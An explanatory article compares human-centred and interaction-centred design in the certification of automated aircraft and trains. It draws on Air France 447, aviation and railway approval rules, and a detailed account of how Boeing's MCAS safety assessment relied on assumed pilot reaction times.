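# Human-centred and interaction-centred design in the certification of autonomous aircraft and trains

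## Background: two ways to design automation, and how aircraft and railways are approved

Automation in aircraft and trains does work that pilots and drivers once did by hand, such as holding a height, following a route or braking for a signal. In human-centred design, engineers start with the tasks, abilities and limits of the people who will use the automation, and test the design with them. Engineers can also use what Ming Hou, a scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada, calls interaction-centred design. They treat operator, machine and surroundings as one system and specify how information and control pass between operator and machine. With either approach, a public authority must accept the engineers' evidence before the aircraft or train carries passengers. Much of that evidence concerns people, including whether a pilot will notice a fault and how much training the pilot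 needs to respond correctly.

Any difference between the two approaches should show at a handover, when control passes from machine to person or back. Air France flight 447 is a well-documented case. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disengaged, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their normal protection against a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Two copilots had to fly by hand. According to the French investigators' findings in AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure or had been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, their inputs had taken the aircraft outside the range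 of speeds and attitudes in which it could fly safely. It fell for about four minutes, and all 228 people aboard died.

The investigators, BEA, divided the flight into three phases, the first ending when the autopilot disconnected. A designer needs to know what the pilot sees and which parts of the automation keep working, both before and after that point. On flight 447 the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to pitch and bank, stayed connected, and the pilot may have followed its commands to pitch up. Checking only that the autopilot disconnected cleanly would have missed this problem. The procedure that the crew did not use includes switching the flight director off. BEA asked the European regulator to review the display's logic so that in a stall it would either disappear or give appropriate orders, as AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed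 Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reported.

An authority must decide years earlier whether to accept an aircraft in which this can happen. It needs to know how often the probes will ice up, how bad the result will be if the crew respond well or badly, and why an ordinary crew should be expected to respond well. Flightglobal reported that BEA attributed the pilot's excessive inputs to startle and "emotional shock", amplified by the lack of training. BEA's 25 recommendations covered both pilot training and cockpit design, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*. To judge whether either remedy is enough, an authority needs some idea of how much the other will help.

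### Human-centred design

The international standard for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed as current in 2025. ISO defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying human factors knowledge. In this definition, a system is usable if specified users can reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use.

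In human-centred design, designers describe the context of use, derive the users' requirements from it, produce a design and evaluate it against those requirements, then repeat the process using what they have learned. The process follows six principles: the design is based on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments; users take part throughout; evaluation from the user's perspective drives changes; the process is iterative; it addresses the whole user experience; and the team includes people from several disciplines. For an autopilot, designers would describe a flight deck in cruise at night, work out what the pilots need when the speed readings fail, build a display, and test it with airline pilots in a simulator. This kind of trial, in which researchers measure how real operators perform with a simulated vehicle or control room, is called a human-in-the-loop simulation.

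Aviation had its own version well before the ISO standard. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA, defined human-centred automation as automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives. The argument starts from the pilot in command's legal responsibility, which is final, for the safety of the flight. The pilot must therefore actually be in command, which requires involvement in the operation, and involvement requires information about it. Because automation can also fail, the pilot must be able to monitor it, which requires its normal behaviour to be predictable enough for the pilot to notice departures from it.

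Billings added two more principles. The automation must also be able to monitor the pilot, because people fail too, and each part of the system must have information about what the others intend, because nobody can check a course of action without knowing its purpose. Billings also limited what can count as human-centred, which matters for driverless trains and pilotless aircraft. A fully autonomous machine is not human-centred "by definition", because the human has no critical role once the design is finished. A remotely controlled aircraft can still count as human-centred, because a pilot manages it.

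### Interaction-centred design

Hou (2025), in *Interaction-Centred Design for Engineering A Resilient Human-AI Symbiotic Partnership*, divided the history of the field into three stages: technology-centred design from the 1950s, human-centred design from the 1980s and interaction-centred design from the 2010s. The designer models something different in each stage.

Technology-centred design is based on a model of the task. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the person, an approach known as the leftover principle. Human-centred design adds a model of the user, covering what the person is doing and how, so that the machine can give appropriate help. This led to adaptive automation, which changes what it does or displays in response to the situation or the operator's state. Interaction-centred design keeps the task model, combines the user and machine in a model of the system,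 and adds a model of the world in which they act.

Flight 447 shows what each step would add. A task model covers holding height and speed. A user model adds that airline pilots seldom fly by hand at cruising altitude and may be startled when they have to. Adding models of the system and the world connects the ice, the autopilot's disconnection, the change of flight-control mode, the flight director that stays on and the pilot's interpretation of all this in a single sequence, which somebody has to specify from end to end. This sequence of models is the core of Hou's full framework, which also includes monitoring of the operator's state.

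From this, Hou argues that human-centred design is insufficient, and can even be harmful, for complex safety-critical systems. Hou relies on two older arguments. In 1990 Kim Vicente, an engineer who studied displays for industrial plants, distinguished work in which a design succeeds if it fits the way its users think from work, such as operating a reactor or an aircraft, in which physical facts determine what succeeds whatever the operator believes. In the second kind of work, a display that matches the operator's mental picture may match an error. The standard example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where an indicator light showed that a valve had received the command to close, and operators mistakenly took it to mean that the valve was shut. In 2005 Donald Norman, one of the founders of user-centred design, complained that the method improves things locally for individual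 users but loses sight of the larger activity. This supports Hou's claim less than Hou suggests, because Norman wanted to repair human-centred design by organising it around activities, and was writing mostly about everyday products.

Sawaragi (2002) had earlier made a deeper criticism in *Human-Automation Coordination Mediated by Reciprocal Sociality*, arguing that human-centred design only optimises the interactions that designers can predict, and that people working with automation produce too many new ones for anybody to predict them all. This is a serious point, but it is a problem for every method that ends in a certificate, because an authority approves a design before service, based on predicted interactions. Specifying those interactions more fully would not make the list complete. ISO concedes that designers cannot specify every detail of an interaction at the start, and its remedy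 is to iterate, but the maker of a certified flight deck is far less free to change it after release than the maker of a website.

### Whether the two are really one

One could object that human-centred design, done properly, already covers the whole system, so the third stage in Hou's sequence is a new name for doing the second well.

The definitions give the objection a good deal of support. Under ISO's definition, an interactive system can include people as well as hardware, software and services. The context of use covers users, goals, tasks, resources and the technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational environment, which is more than a task model and a user model. Billings fits Hou's second stage even less well. He called human-centred automation "a systems concept" and judged the combined system of pilot and automation by how far each makes up for the other's weaknesses.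 Mutual monitoring and knowledge of intent are also about interaction.

Lee and Seppelt later gave similar advice in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, telling designers to concentrate on the joint human-automation system. Their leading example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which lost its satellite positioning signal. The navigation system reverted to estimating position from speed and heading, and the crew followed a convincing electronic chart for more than 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Lee and Seppelt suggest that the accident can be read as a failure of the interface rather than a technical malfunction, because the interface did not support the new task of watching the automation and did nothing to counter the crew's reliance on it. They also explain that takeovers generally go badly because automation removes feedback that operators used to get through their hands, eyes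 and ears, skills fade without practice, and trust lags behind changes in the machine's real performance. They criticise technology-centred design without invoking a third school. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) records that the term *human-centred* has also widened in artificial intelligence research to include joint cognitive systems and shared situation awareness.

The objection is only partly right, however. ISO 9241-210 is a standard for managing a design process. Its examples include vending machines, websites, office software and process control, and its scope excludes detailed treatment of health and safety. A team could follow all six principles without ever listing which automatic functions stay active after the autopilot disconnects. Billings's version applies more directly to the cockpit, but it decides in advance that the pilot is in command. It treats the automation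 as a tool or resource that the pilot is responsible for managing. In Hou's approach, authority can pass in either direction whenever the situation requires, so the designer has to state the conditions for each transfer. Even this difference is smaller than it looks, because Hou (2021), in *Interaction-Centred Design for Optimizing Human-Autonomy Symbiosis Technology*, advised designers to believe more in the human in an emergency.

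The accidents also cannot show that one design method is better than another. Hou presents flight 447 as a case of design flaws and compares it with US Airways flight 1549, which lost engine power about two minutes after take-off from New York in January 2009. Its pilot landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. In both cases, the pilots went suddenly from supervising the automation to controlling the aircraft. But both aircraft were Airbuses with similar control philosophies, and their failures were quite different.

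The objection is therefore mostly right about the definitions, at least for Billings. A conscientious team would do the work both approaches call for, but the approaches require different documentation, which matters a great deal in certification. Human-centred design requires a team to show that representative users can do their tasks with the system. Interaction-centred design requires it to record what each side has, sends and controls before, during and after a handover, and to test that.

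### How an authority approves a large aeroplane

In European Union aviation law, certification means recognising, through a certificate and after an appropriate assessment, that a product, organisation or person complies with the applicable requirements (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*). The first step is to set the certification basis, the list of rules that a particular product must meet. For a large aeroplane, it consists mainly of Part 25 of the US regulations or its European counterpart, CS-25, together with special conditions that the authority writes for new features that the existing rules do not cover.

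For each rule, the applicant then proposes a means of compliance, which is the analysis, test, simulation or inspection that will show that the product meets the rule. Authorities publish methods they are prepared to accept. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes "acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting section 25.1309, the rule on equipment and systems. An applicant may propose another method, and the FAA may ask for more if the published one is not enough in a particular case.

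A safety case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Railways and defence ministries often require a document of that name. The certification of large aeroplanes follows similar logic but spreads the content over safety assessments and compliance reports. For the loss of airspeed readings, the applicant might argue that the aircraft remains safe because the loss is rare and crews will apply the drill. The evidence would include records of the probes' reliability, simulator trials and a training syllabus. The part of the argument about the crew is operator credit, which means that the applicant relies on a person to notice the failure and act correctly in time.

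Operator credit is built into a basic part of the rules, the grading of failures. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and permits a lower probability for those with worse effects. This probability is averaged over all the flying hours of all aircraft of the type.

| Class | Effect on the crew | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Permitted probability per flight hour |
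|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No extra workload | Inconvenience at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work, well within the crew's capabilities | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | "Probable": may exceed 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | Significantly more work, or conditions that impair efficiency | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | "Remote": about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Distress or workload so great that nobody can rely on the crew to do their tasks accurately or completely | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | "Extremely remote": about 10⁻⁷ or less |
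| Catastrophic | Usually unable to continue safe flight and landing | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable": about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure, one event in a billion flight hours, comes from accident records. Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours from operational and airframe causes. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this total was then divided by 100, an assumed round number of failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ for each. The result has nevertheless become standard, and Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, explains that the European definition of "extremely improbable"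 is an average probability "of the order of" 10⁻⁹ or less. The FAA also requires applicants to assume that any single component will fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result is not catastrophic.

Three of the five classes depend partly on how the crew will cope, so classifying a failure can require a prediction about people. If pilots who lose their airspeed readings to iced probes can be expected to hold pitch and thrust and work through a drill, the condition may be no worse than major. If they cannot, the same condition is catastrophic, and its permitted probability is ten thousand times lower. An applicant who is too optimistic about the crew will build equipment to too low a standard, and the mistake will not appear in the reliability figures.

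Authorities do not ask for a measured figure for the crew's reliability, which would be very hard to obtain. Suppose that a combination of faults arises once in 100,000 flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the pilot acts. To keep the probability of losing the aircraft this way to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the pilot may fail at most once in 10,000 such events. Demonstrating that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 simulated events in a row without a failure (roughly three divided by the failure rate), and the pilots in the simulator would be expecting trouble. Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, which the 2024 edition replaced, analysts made a yes-or-no judgement about the crew instead of estimating a probability. They could treat the crew's corrective action as certain if the crew could recognise the indications and the workload was not excessive.

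The US Congress has since pressed for more, and under a 2020 law the FAA now stresses that applicants must clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times to them. An authority can check this documentation, but the response times are only as reliable as the trials used to measure them.

Engineers usually analyse failures with fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and with tables of the ways each part can fail. Lanzi and colleagues judge these techniques unsuitable for human performance because they cannot deal well enough with dependencies and events that unfold over time. For example, a pilot's second action depends on what the first one did to the aircraft and on what the display showed in between. Evidence about a handover must therefore come mostly from simulation with real operators, flight tests and experience in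 service.

### How an authority approves a railway system

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a train can stop in most circumstances. Designers can usually make the brakes come on when the automation fails, which gives the person who takes over minutes to think. The hard cases are those where stopping is dangerous, such as when there is smoke in a tunnel, or where someone must decide whether it is safe to move again.

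On European main-line railways, whoever introduces new technology or procedures must show that overall safety for passengers, staff and third parties will be at least equivalent to the present level (Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi, 2025, *Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems*). The technical specifications for interoperability, which are common European requirements for subsystems such as rolling stock and signalling, largely fill the role that the certification basis has for aircraft, together with national rules where these still apply. The interoperability directive does not cover metros, which are approved under national law.

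Engineers follow a process from the European standard EN 50126, which divides the life of a railway system into twelve phases, from concept to decommissioning. The developers define the system and its operating context, analyse the risks, write safety requirements and apportion them among the parts of the system. Design, manufacture, integration, validation and acceptance follow, and monitoring continues in service. Apportionment is the most important phase for the role of people, because this is when developers may assign a safety requirement to a driver or controller instead of a piece of equipment.

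In addition to the standard, an EU regulation sets out a common safety method for risk assessment. The organisation proposing a change first decides whether the change is significant for safety. If it is, the proposer identifies the hazards and shows that the risk from each is acceptable, either by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessment body then reviews the work.

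The regulation sets design targets for explicit estimates. If a failure of a technical system could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the failure rate need not be lower than 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. The figure is 10⁻⁷ if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. These targets resemble the aviation numbers but cover only technical systems, which the regulation defines to exclude human operators and their actions. The proposer therefore has to justify the operator's part by one of the three routes above. The word "directly" also allows some credit for the operator, because a proposer can argue that a failure does not lead directly to an accident if an attentive driver can intervene.

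A four-step scale describes how much a train's driver still does. The international standard IEC 62290-1 defines each step, or Grade of Automation (GoA), by how staff and technical systems share responsibility for the basic functions of running a train.

| Grade | Who drives | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | A driver, with automatic protection against excessive speed and passing the end of a movement authority | Driver |
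| GoA2 | Automation controls traction and braking; the driver watches the line and takes over if needed | Driver in the cab |
| GoA3 | Automation | An attendant, who need not be in a cab |
| GoA4 | Automation, including responses to disruption | None needed |

The scale divides up functions, much as a task model does, but does not cover transitions between grades. Tonk and colleagues are working on that gap using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats an accident as a failure of control and looks for unsafe commands, missing feedback and misunderstandings as well as broken parts. The analyst states the losses and hazards to avoid, draws the control structure, identifies when each control action would be unsafe, and then looks for the causes. Tonk and colleagues have drawn the structure for GoA2, with the driver and automation as joint controllers of the train and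 arrows for every command and piece of feedback. They have yet to do the hazard analysis that would use this structure. They expect it to reveal problems such as mode confusion, in which a driver misjudges what the automation is currently doing, and they regard changes of grade during operation as particularly important. They do not call this interaction-centred design, but specifying who controls what, and on what information, is very close to what Hou asks for.

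### The two labels in official texts

No civil certification rule for aircraft or trains requires applicants to demonstrate human-centred or interaction-centred design by name. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the FAA's Human Factors Design Standard, does recommend "human-centered automation" over automation installed because the technology is available, citing Billings, but the standard applies mainly to equipment that the FAA itself acquires. According to Lanzi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency describes its plans for artificial intelligence as human-centric. Hou reports that NATO adopted interaction-centred design as guidance for two recommendations on military drones, one on fitting people and systems together and one on sensing and avoiding other aircraft. An IEEE SMC (2024) lecture notice likewise credits the approach with guiding international standards. Both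 claims come from the approach's originator or were made on the originator's behalf, and a NATO recommendation does not bind a civil authority.

The closest rule in substance is section 25.1302 of the large-aeroplane requirements, which covers systems used by the flight crew. It requires controls and information that let the crew do their tasks, predictable and unambiguous system behaviour, the means for the crew to intervene, and help in managing the errors they will make. An applicant can meet parts of it by testing displays with pilots, but the intervention requirement is harder to satisfy without also analysing what the automation does when the pilot intervenes.

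## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment that relied on pilots' reactions

The Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017 with an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down, stop when the pilot overrode it, and start again five seconds later. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied heavily on operator credit, meaning it assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, the pilots would notice and correct it within a few seconds. On two flights the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died.

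Three official inquiries examined that assessment. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Three weeks later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team of 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities under an independent chair, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation.

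### What MCAS did

The MAX is the fourth generation of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of the previous generation, the 737 NG. Boeing found early on that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already steep. Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and wrote the MCAS software to counter the remaining tendency. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its pitch without constant force on the control column.

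The NTSB describes this sequence:

1. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. If the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor rose above a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with electric trim switches on the control wheel.
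5. If the pilot used the switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

This loop ends by itself when the sensor is working, because the reading falls as the nose drops. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, the loop does not end, and each correction by the pilot only restarts the five-second wait. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. JATR found no comparison between the sensors, and no limit on MCAS's authority that would have kept the effects of such a failure within the severity Boeing had assigned to it.

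The false reading also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook, which normally means a stall is near, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. A crew therefore faced what looked like several faults at once, and the stabiliser was not the most obvious.

### Three flights with the same fault

The first crew to meet the problem, on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, survived. The aircraft's left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down several times, and the crew trimmed it back up each time before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

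The next crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, as flight 610, on 29 October 2018. They had the same sensor fault, shaking column and disagreement between instruments. After they retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. They trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later the stabiliser moved nose-down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered nearly every movement but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

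On 7 November the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, with instructions to set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches after two MCAS activations, but by then the aircraft was out of trim and nose-heavy, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The switches had turned off the trim motor, so the pilots could trim only with a hand wheel. JATR notes that the force needed to turn the wheel rises with speed and with how far the aircraft is out of trim. The flight recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, consistent with someone having switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people aboard died in the crash.

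These three flights are a small sample, but they are the only ones in the NTSB's account in which airline crews encountered the fault. None of the crews did what Boeing had assumed. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said in the agency's announcement that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

### How Boeing assessed the risk

Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would move the stabiliser when it should not. For the normal range of flight, it classified this failure as major, the middle of the five severity classes. Boeing later told the NTSB it had concluded that the crew would readily notice the movement from the turning trim wheel, the change of flight path or the force on the column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim. It had also concluded that if the movement continued, the crew would recognise a runaway stabiliser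 and follow the existing procedure for that failure.

These conclusions came from assumptions that Boeing used for all its models and that were consistent with FAA guidance. The most important was that a pilot who feels a heavy column "will take immediate action" to trim the force away.

JATR examined how many seconds an "immediate" response was assumed to take. Under FAA guidance, test pilots who try out a failure in flight wait before responding, to allow for an ordinary pilot's delay. This delay is often taken to be one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. Manufacturers seemed to have turned this test procedure into a design assumption that a pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

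The review team could find no study to support the four seconds. The three-second part goes back at least to FAA guidance of 1968 on autopilots, when crews watched the autopilot constantly because it was less reliable. Several FAA studies had found that private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Airline crews may react differently from private pilots, but a NASA study of working airline pilots also found times substantially longer than the guidance allows, even for events that the pilots expected. Under the guidance, manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they had little reason to check whether pilots took longer.

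In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic", according to CBS News' account of the House report. Fortune (2020) described an email from that November in which one employee told another that "the reaction time was long". A single trial on an early version of MCAS cannot establish how long pilots usually take. But test pilots are more skilled than most, and this one knew that something was being tested, so Boeing should have run more trials. AirInsight reported that four Boeing employees who were authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew of the result, and that the House committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

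#### MCAS grew, but the written analysis did not

Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare situation, steep turns at high speed, and had already used a version of it on a military tanker based on the 767. Flight tests of the MAX showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near the stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016. According to the covering letter to JATR's findings, MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

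The safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified revision E. JATR saw no documented safety analysis of any revision after C. According to the NTSB, however, Boeing told investigators that pilots had re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the change and left its classification unchanged. The two accounts can both be true, since Boeing may well have re-evaluated the hazard without leaving a record that an authority could check.

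Boeing also concluded that several false activations in a row would be no worse than one, because the crew would trim the aircraft back after each. Because of this assumption, the analysis left out the failure that later occurred, in which a crew trims back slightly too little after each activation and the error builds up.

#### The test without the alarms

In the simulator trials behind the major classification, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the response to the movement regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The trials therefore had no shaking column and no messages about disagreeing airspeed and altitude. They showed that pilots could probably deal with a runaway stabiliser when it was the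 only thing wrong.

A separate analysis of combined failures might have filled this gap, but it examined only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one is lost and the other gives false readings. That case was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The milder case, false readings from a single sensor, had become much more dangerous, but nobody reassessed it. The certification rules for modified aircraft also made a reassessment less likely, because they focus on what a manufacturer has changed and what the change affects. Boeing had not changed the sensors and MCAS did not affect them, although their readings affected MCAS. JATR recommended extending the rules to cover unchanged systems that affect changed ones.

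The FAA was in a poor position to notice this. It first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated that review to Boeing's certification unit. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw the unit, which had about 1,500.

### What a slower pilot would have done to the design

The assumed response time determined MCAS's severity class, which set how reliable the equipment had to be. If a pilot takes ten seconds instead of four, the stabiliser moves 2.7 degrees instead of about 1.1, roughly a full MCAS activation. The control column then takes much more force to move, and the crew still has to work out which of several alarms matters. To see the effect on the design, suppose that an angle-of-attack sensor sticks at a high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate chosen only for illustration.

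| What the crew does | Class | Permitted rate per flight hour | Is one such sensor enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trims back within about four seconds, every time | Major | 10⁻⁵ | Yes, just |
| Responds late, under very heavy workload | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | No, it fails 100 times too often |
| Does not recover | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | No, however reliable it is |

The requirement in the last row allows no exceptions because no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. A manufacturer that accepted the test pilot's 2012 verdict would have had to find another design.

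The obvious design compares both sensors and switches MCAS off when they disagree. A false activation then requires both sensors to stick at high readings at the same time. If their failures were independent, this would happen at a rate of about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. Real sensors are not fully independent, since ice or a maintenance error can affect both, but the estimate is low enough to leave a margin for this. The drawback is that MCAS will sometimes be unavailable. Boeing had rated the loss of MCAS as minor and was prepared to accept it once in 1,000 flight hours, so by its own figures the drawback was small. JATR was less sure of that rating, because the MAX needed MCAS to meet the handling rules.

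Boeing gave a false activation a more severe classification, hazardous, only outside the normal range of speeds and manoeuvres. To meet the probability limit of 10⁻⁷ for that class, it multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the assumed probability of being in that part of the flight envelope. The equipment's own failure probability then only had to be about 10⁻⁴. JATR objected that the 10⁻³ comes from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it in this way is not standard practice.

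The single sensor also went against Boeing's own instructions for safe design, under which engineers should first try to remove a hazard, then protect against it or warn of it, and rely on the pilot only as a last resort. JATR thought that Boeing had used the hazard assessment to document a design it had already chosen. If so, the four-second assumption about pilots' reactions served more to justify keeping the design than to predict what pilots would do.

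### Training that left MCAS out

Boeing set out to sell the MAX as an aircraft that 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. They would learn how it differed from the NG through level B training, which a pilot can complete on a computer. Avoiding simulator sessions made the aircraft cheaper for airlines and so helped to win orders, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The goal of avoiding them also gave Boeing a reason not to draw attention to MCAS. The House report, as quoted by AirInsight, describes a 2013 decision not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function", for fear of higher costs and "a greater certification and training impact".

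The FAA asked whether the many small differences between the NG and the MAX might together require more than level B training. Boeing answered that there was no precedent in its earlier projects for adding up the differences and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted the answer on 26 January 2016. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual early that year, at about the time it extended MCAS to low speeds. JATR found no formal process by which the different specialists had agreed to the removal. As a result, the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of what MCAS did.

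The safety assessment and the training plan thus depended on each other. In the assessment, Boeing relied on trained pilots to recognise the failure, but it planned the training as if pilots did not need to know about MCAS. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have long experience of the NG, but Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer of flight 302 had gone straight to the MAX. Even the existing simulator exercise for a runaway stabiliser did not teach pilots how hard the trim wheel becomes to turn at high speed.

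Boeing reversed both decisions after the accidents. By September 2020 it had agreed to connect MCAS to two sensors and was recommending simulator training before the MAX returned to service, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. The FAA lifted its grounding order that November. The FAA's (2021) review of the return to service listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands among the safety issues that Boeing had to address.

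### Rule 25.1302 and whether it applied

A rule for this kind of problem already existed. According to FlightGlobal, regulators traditionally left human factors largely to test pilots, who might order a warning device to help less skilled colleagues and then approve the aircraft. Early ergonomics often meant checking that the pilot could reach the levers. *User Centered Design (VII)* (Xu, 2021) reports that an FAA study begun in 1999 found 35 human factors problems in the certification requirements, which dealt with people in general terms and one system at a time. Amending individual rules would not solve these problems, so the study recommended a new rule organised around the pilot's tasks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in 2007 as CS 25.1302, and the FAA followed in 2013.

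The rule covers systems and equipment that the flight crew uses from its normal seats. The applicant must show that qualified and trained crew members can safely perform all the tasks associated with this equipment, using each item alone and in combination with the others. Paragraphs (a) and (b) require the controls and information for these tasks to be clear and unambiguous, accessible when the crew needs them, and sufficient to make the crew aware of the effects of its actions. Paragraph (c) covers predictable behaviour and the crew's means of intervening. Paragraph (d), on managing errors, applies as far as practicable to errors that can reasonably be expected in service, but not to acts of bad faith or skill-related errors in manual flying.

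Paragraph (c) bears most directly on design approach. When EASA proposed the rule, the manufacturer Raytheon asked it to delete both halves of the paragraph as vague and redundant. EASA refused, explaining in its *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 15-2004* that the requirement for predictable behaviour concerns "the interaction between the crew and the equipment's behaviour", while the earlier paragraphs deal only with the interface. This distinction is close to Hou's, although EASA did not call it interaction-centred design.

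#### How an applicant shows compliance

An applicant first identifies the equipment that crews use and the tasks they do with it, then picks out the features that are new, complex or closely integrated with other systems. These need stronger evidence. For a familiar item, a description, a calculation or a statement that it resembles an approved design may be enough. For other items, the applicant runs evaluations with pilots in a mock-up, a simulator or an aircraft, and may have to carry out formal tests. EASA declined to publish a list of errors for applicants to consider because no list could cover every design. It expects to agree on the errors case by case.

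The value of a simulator evaluation depends on its scenarios and on who flies them. A good evaluation of MCAS would have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, failed one sensor without warning just after take-off, and let every alert the fault caused appear. The researchers would have recorded what the crew noticed, which checklist they chose and how far out of trim the aircraft was at each moment. Flight tests would have checked that the simulator behaved like the aircraft. JATR found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force on the manual trim wheel. It therefore would not have revealed the difficulty that the crew of flight 302 later faced.

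JATR also found that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots were representative of the pilots who would fly the MAX. In the FAA's validation flights for training, an experienced airline captain flew with an experienced test pilot. Such a crew can show that a task is possible, but its performance is weak evidence of how often an ordinary crew will manage it.

#### What the manufacturers objected to

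Airbus objected that Europe was acting before the FAA had made its intentions clear, so manufacturers might face different requirements in Europe and the United States. It also said that human factors demonstrations were "usually heavy and costly" and that an existing interim policy already dealt with the subject through special conditions. It did not dispute that human factors needed attention. EASA replied that it was working with the FAA, which intended to follow its lead. The FAA did so six years later, so Airbus had a point about timing, but its objection does not show that the rule asked for the wrong evidence.

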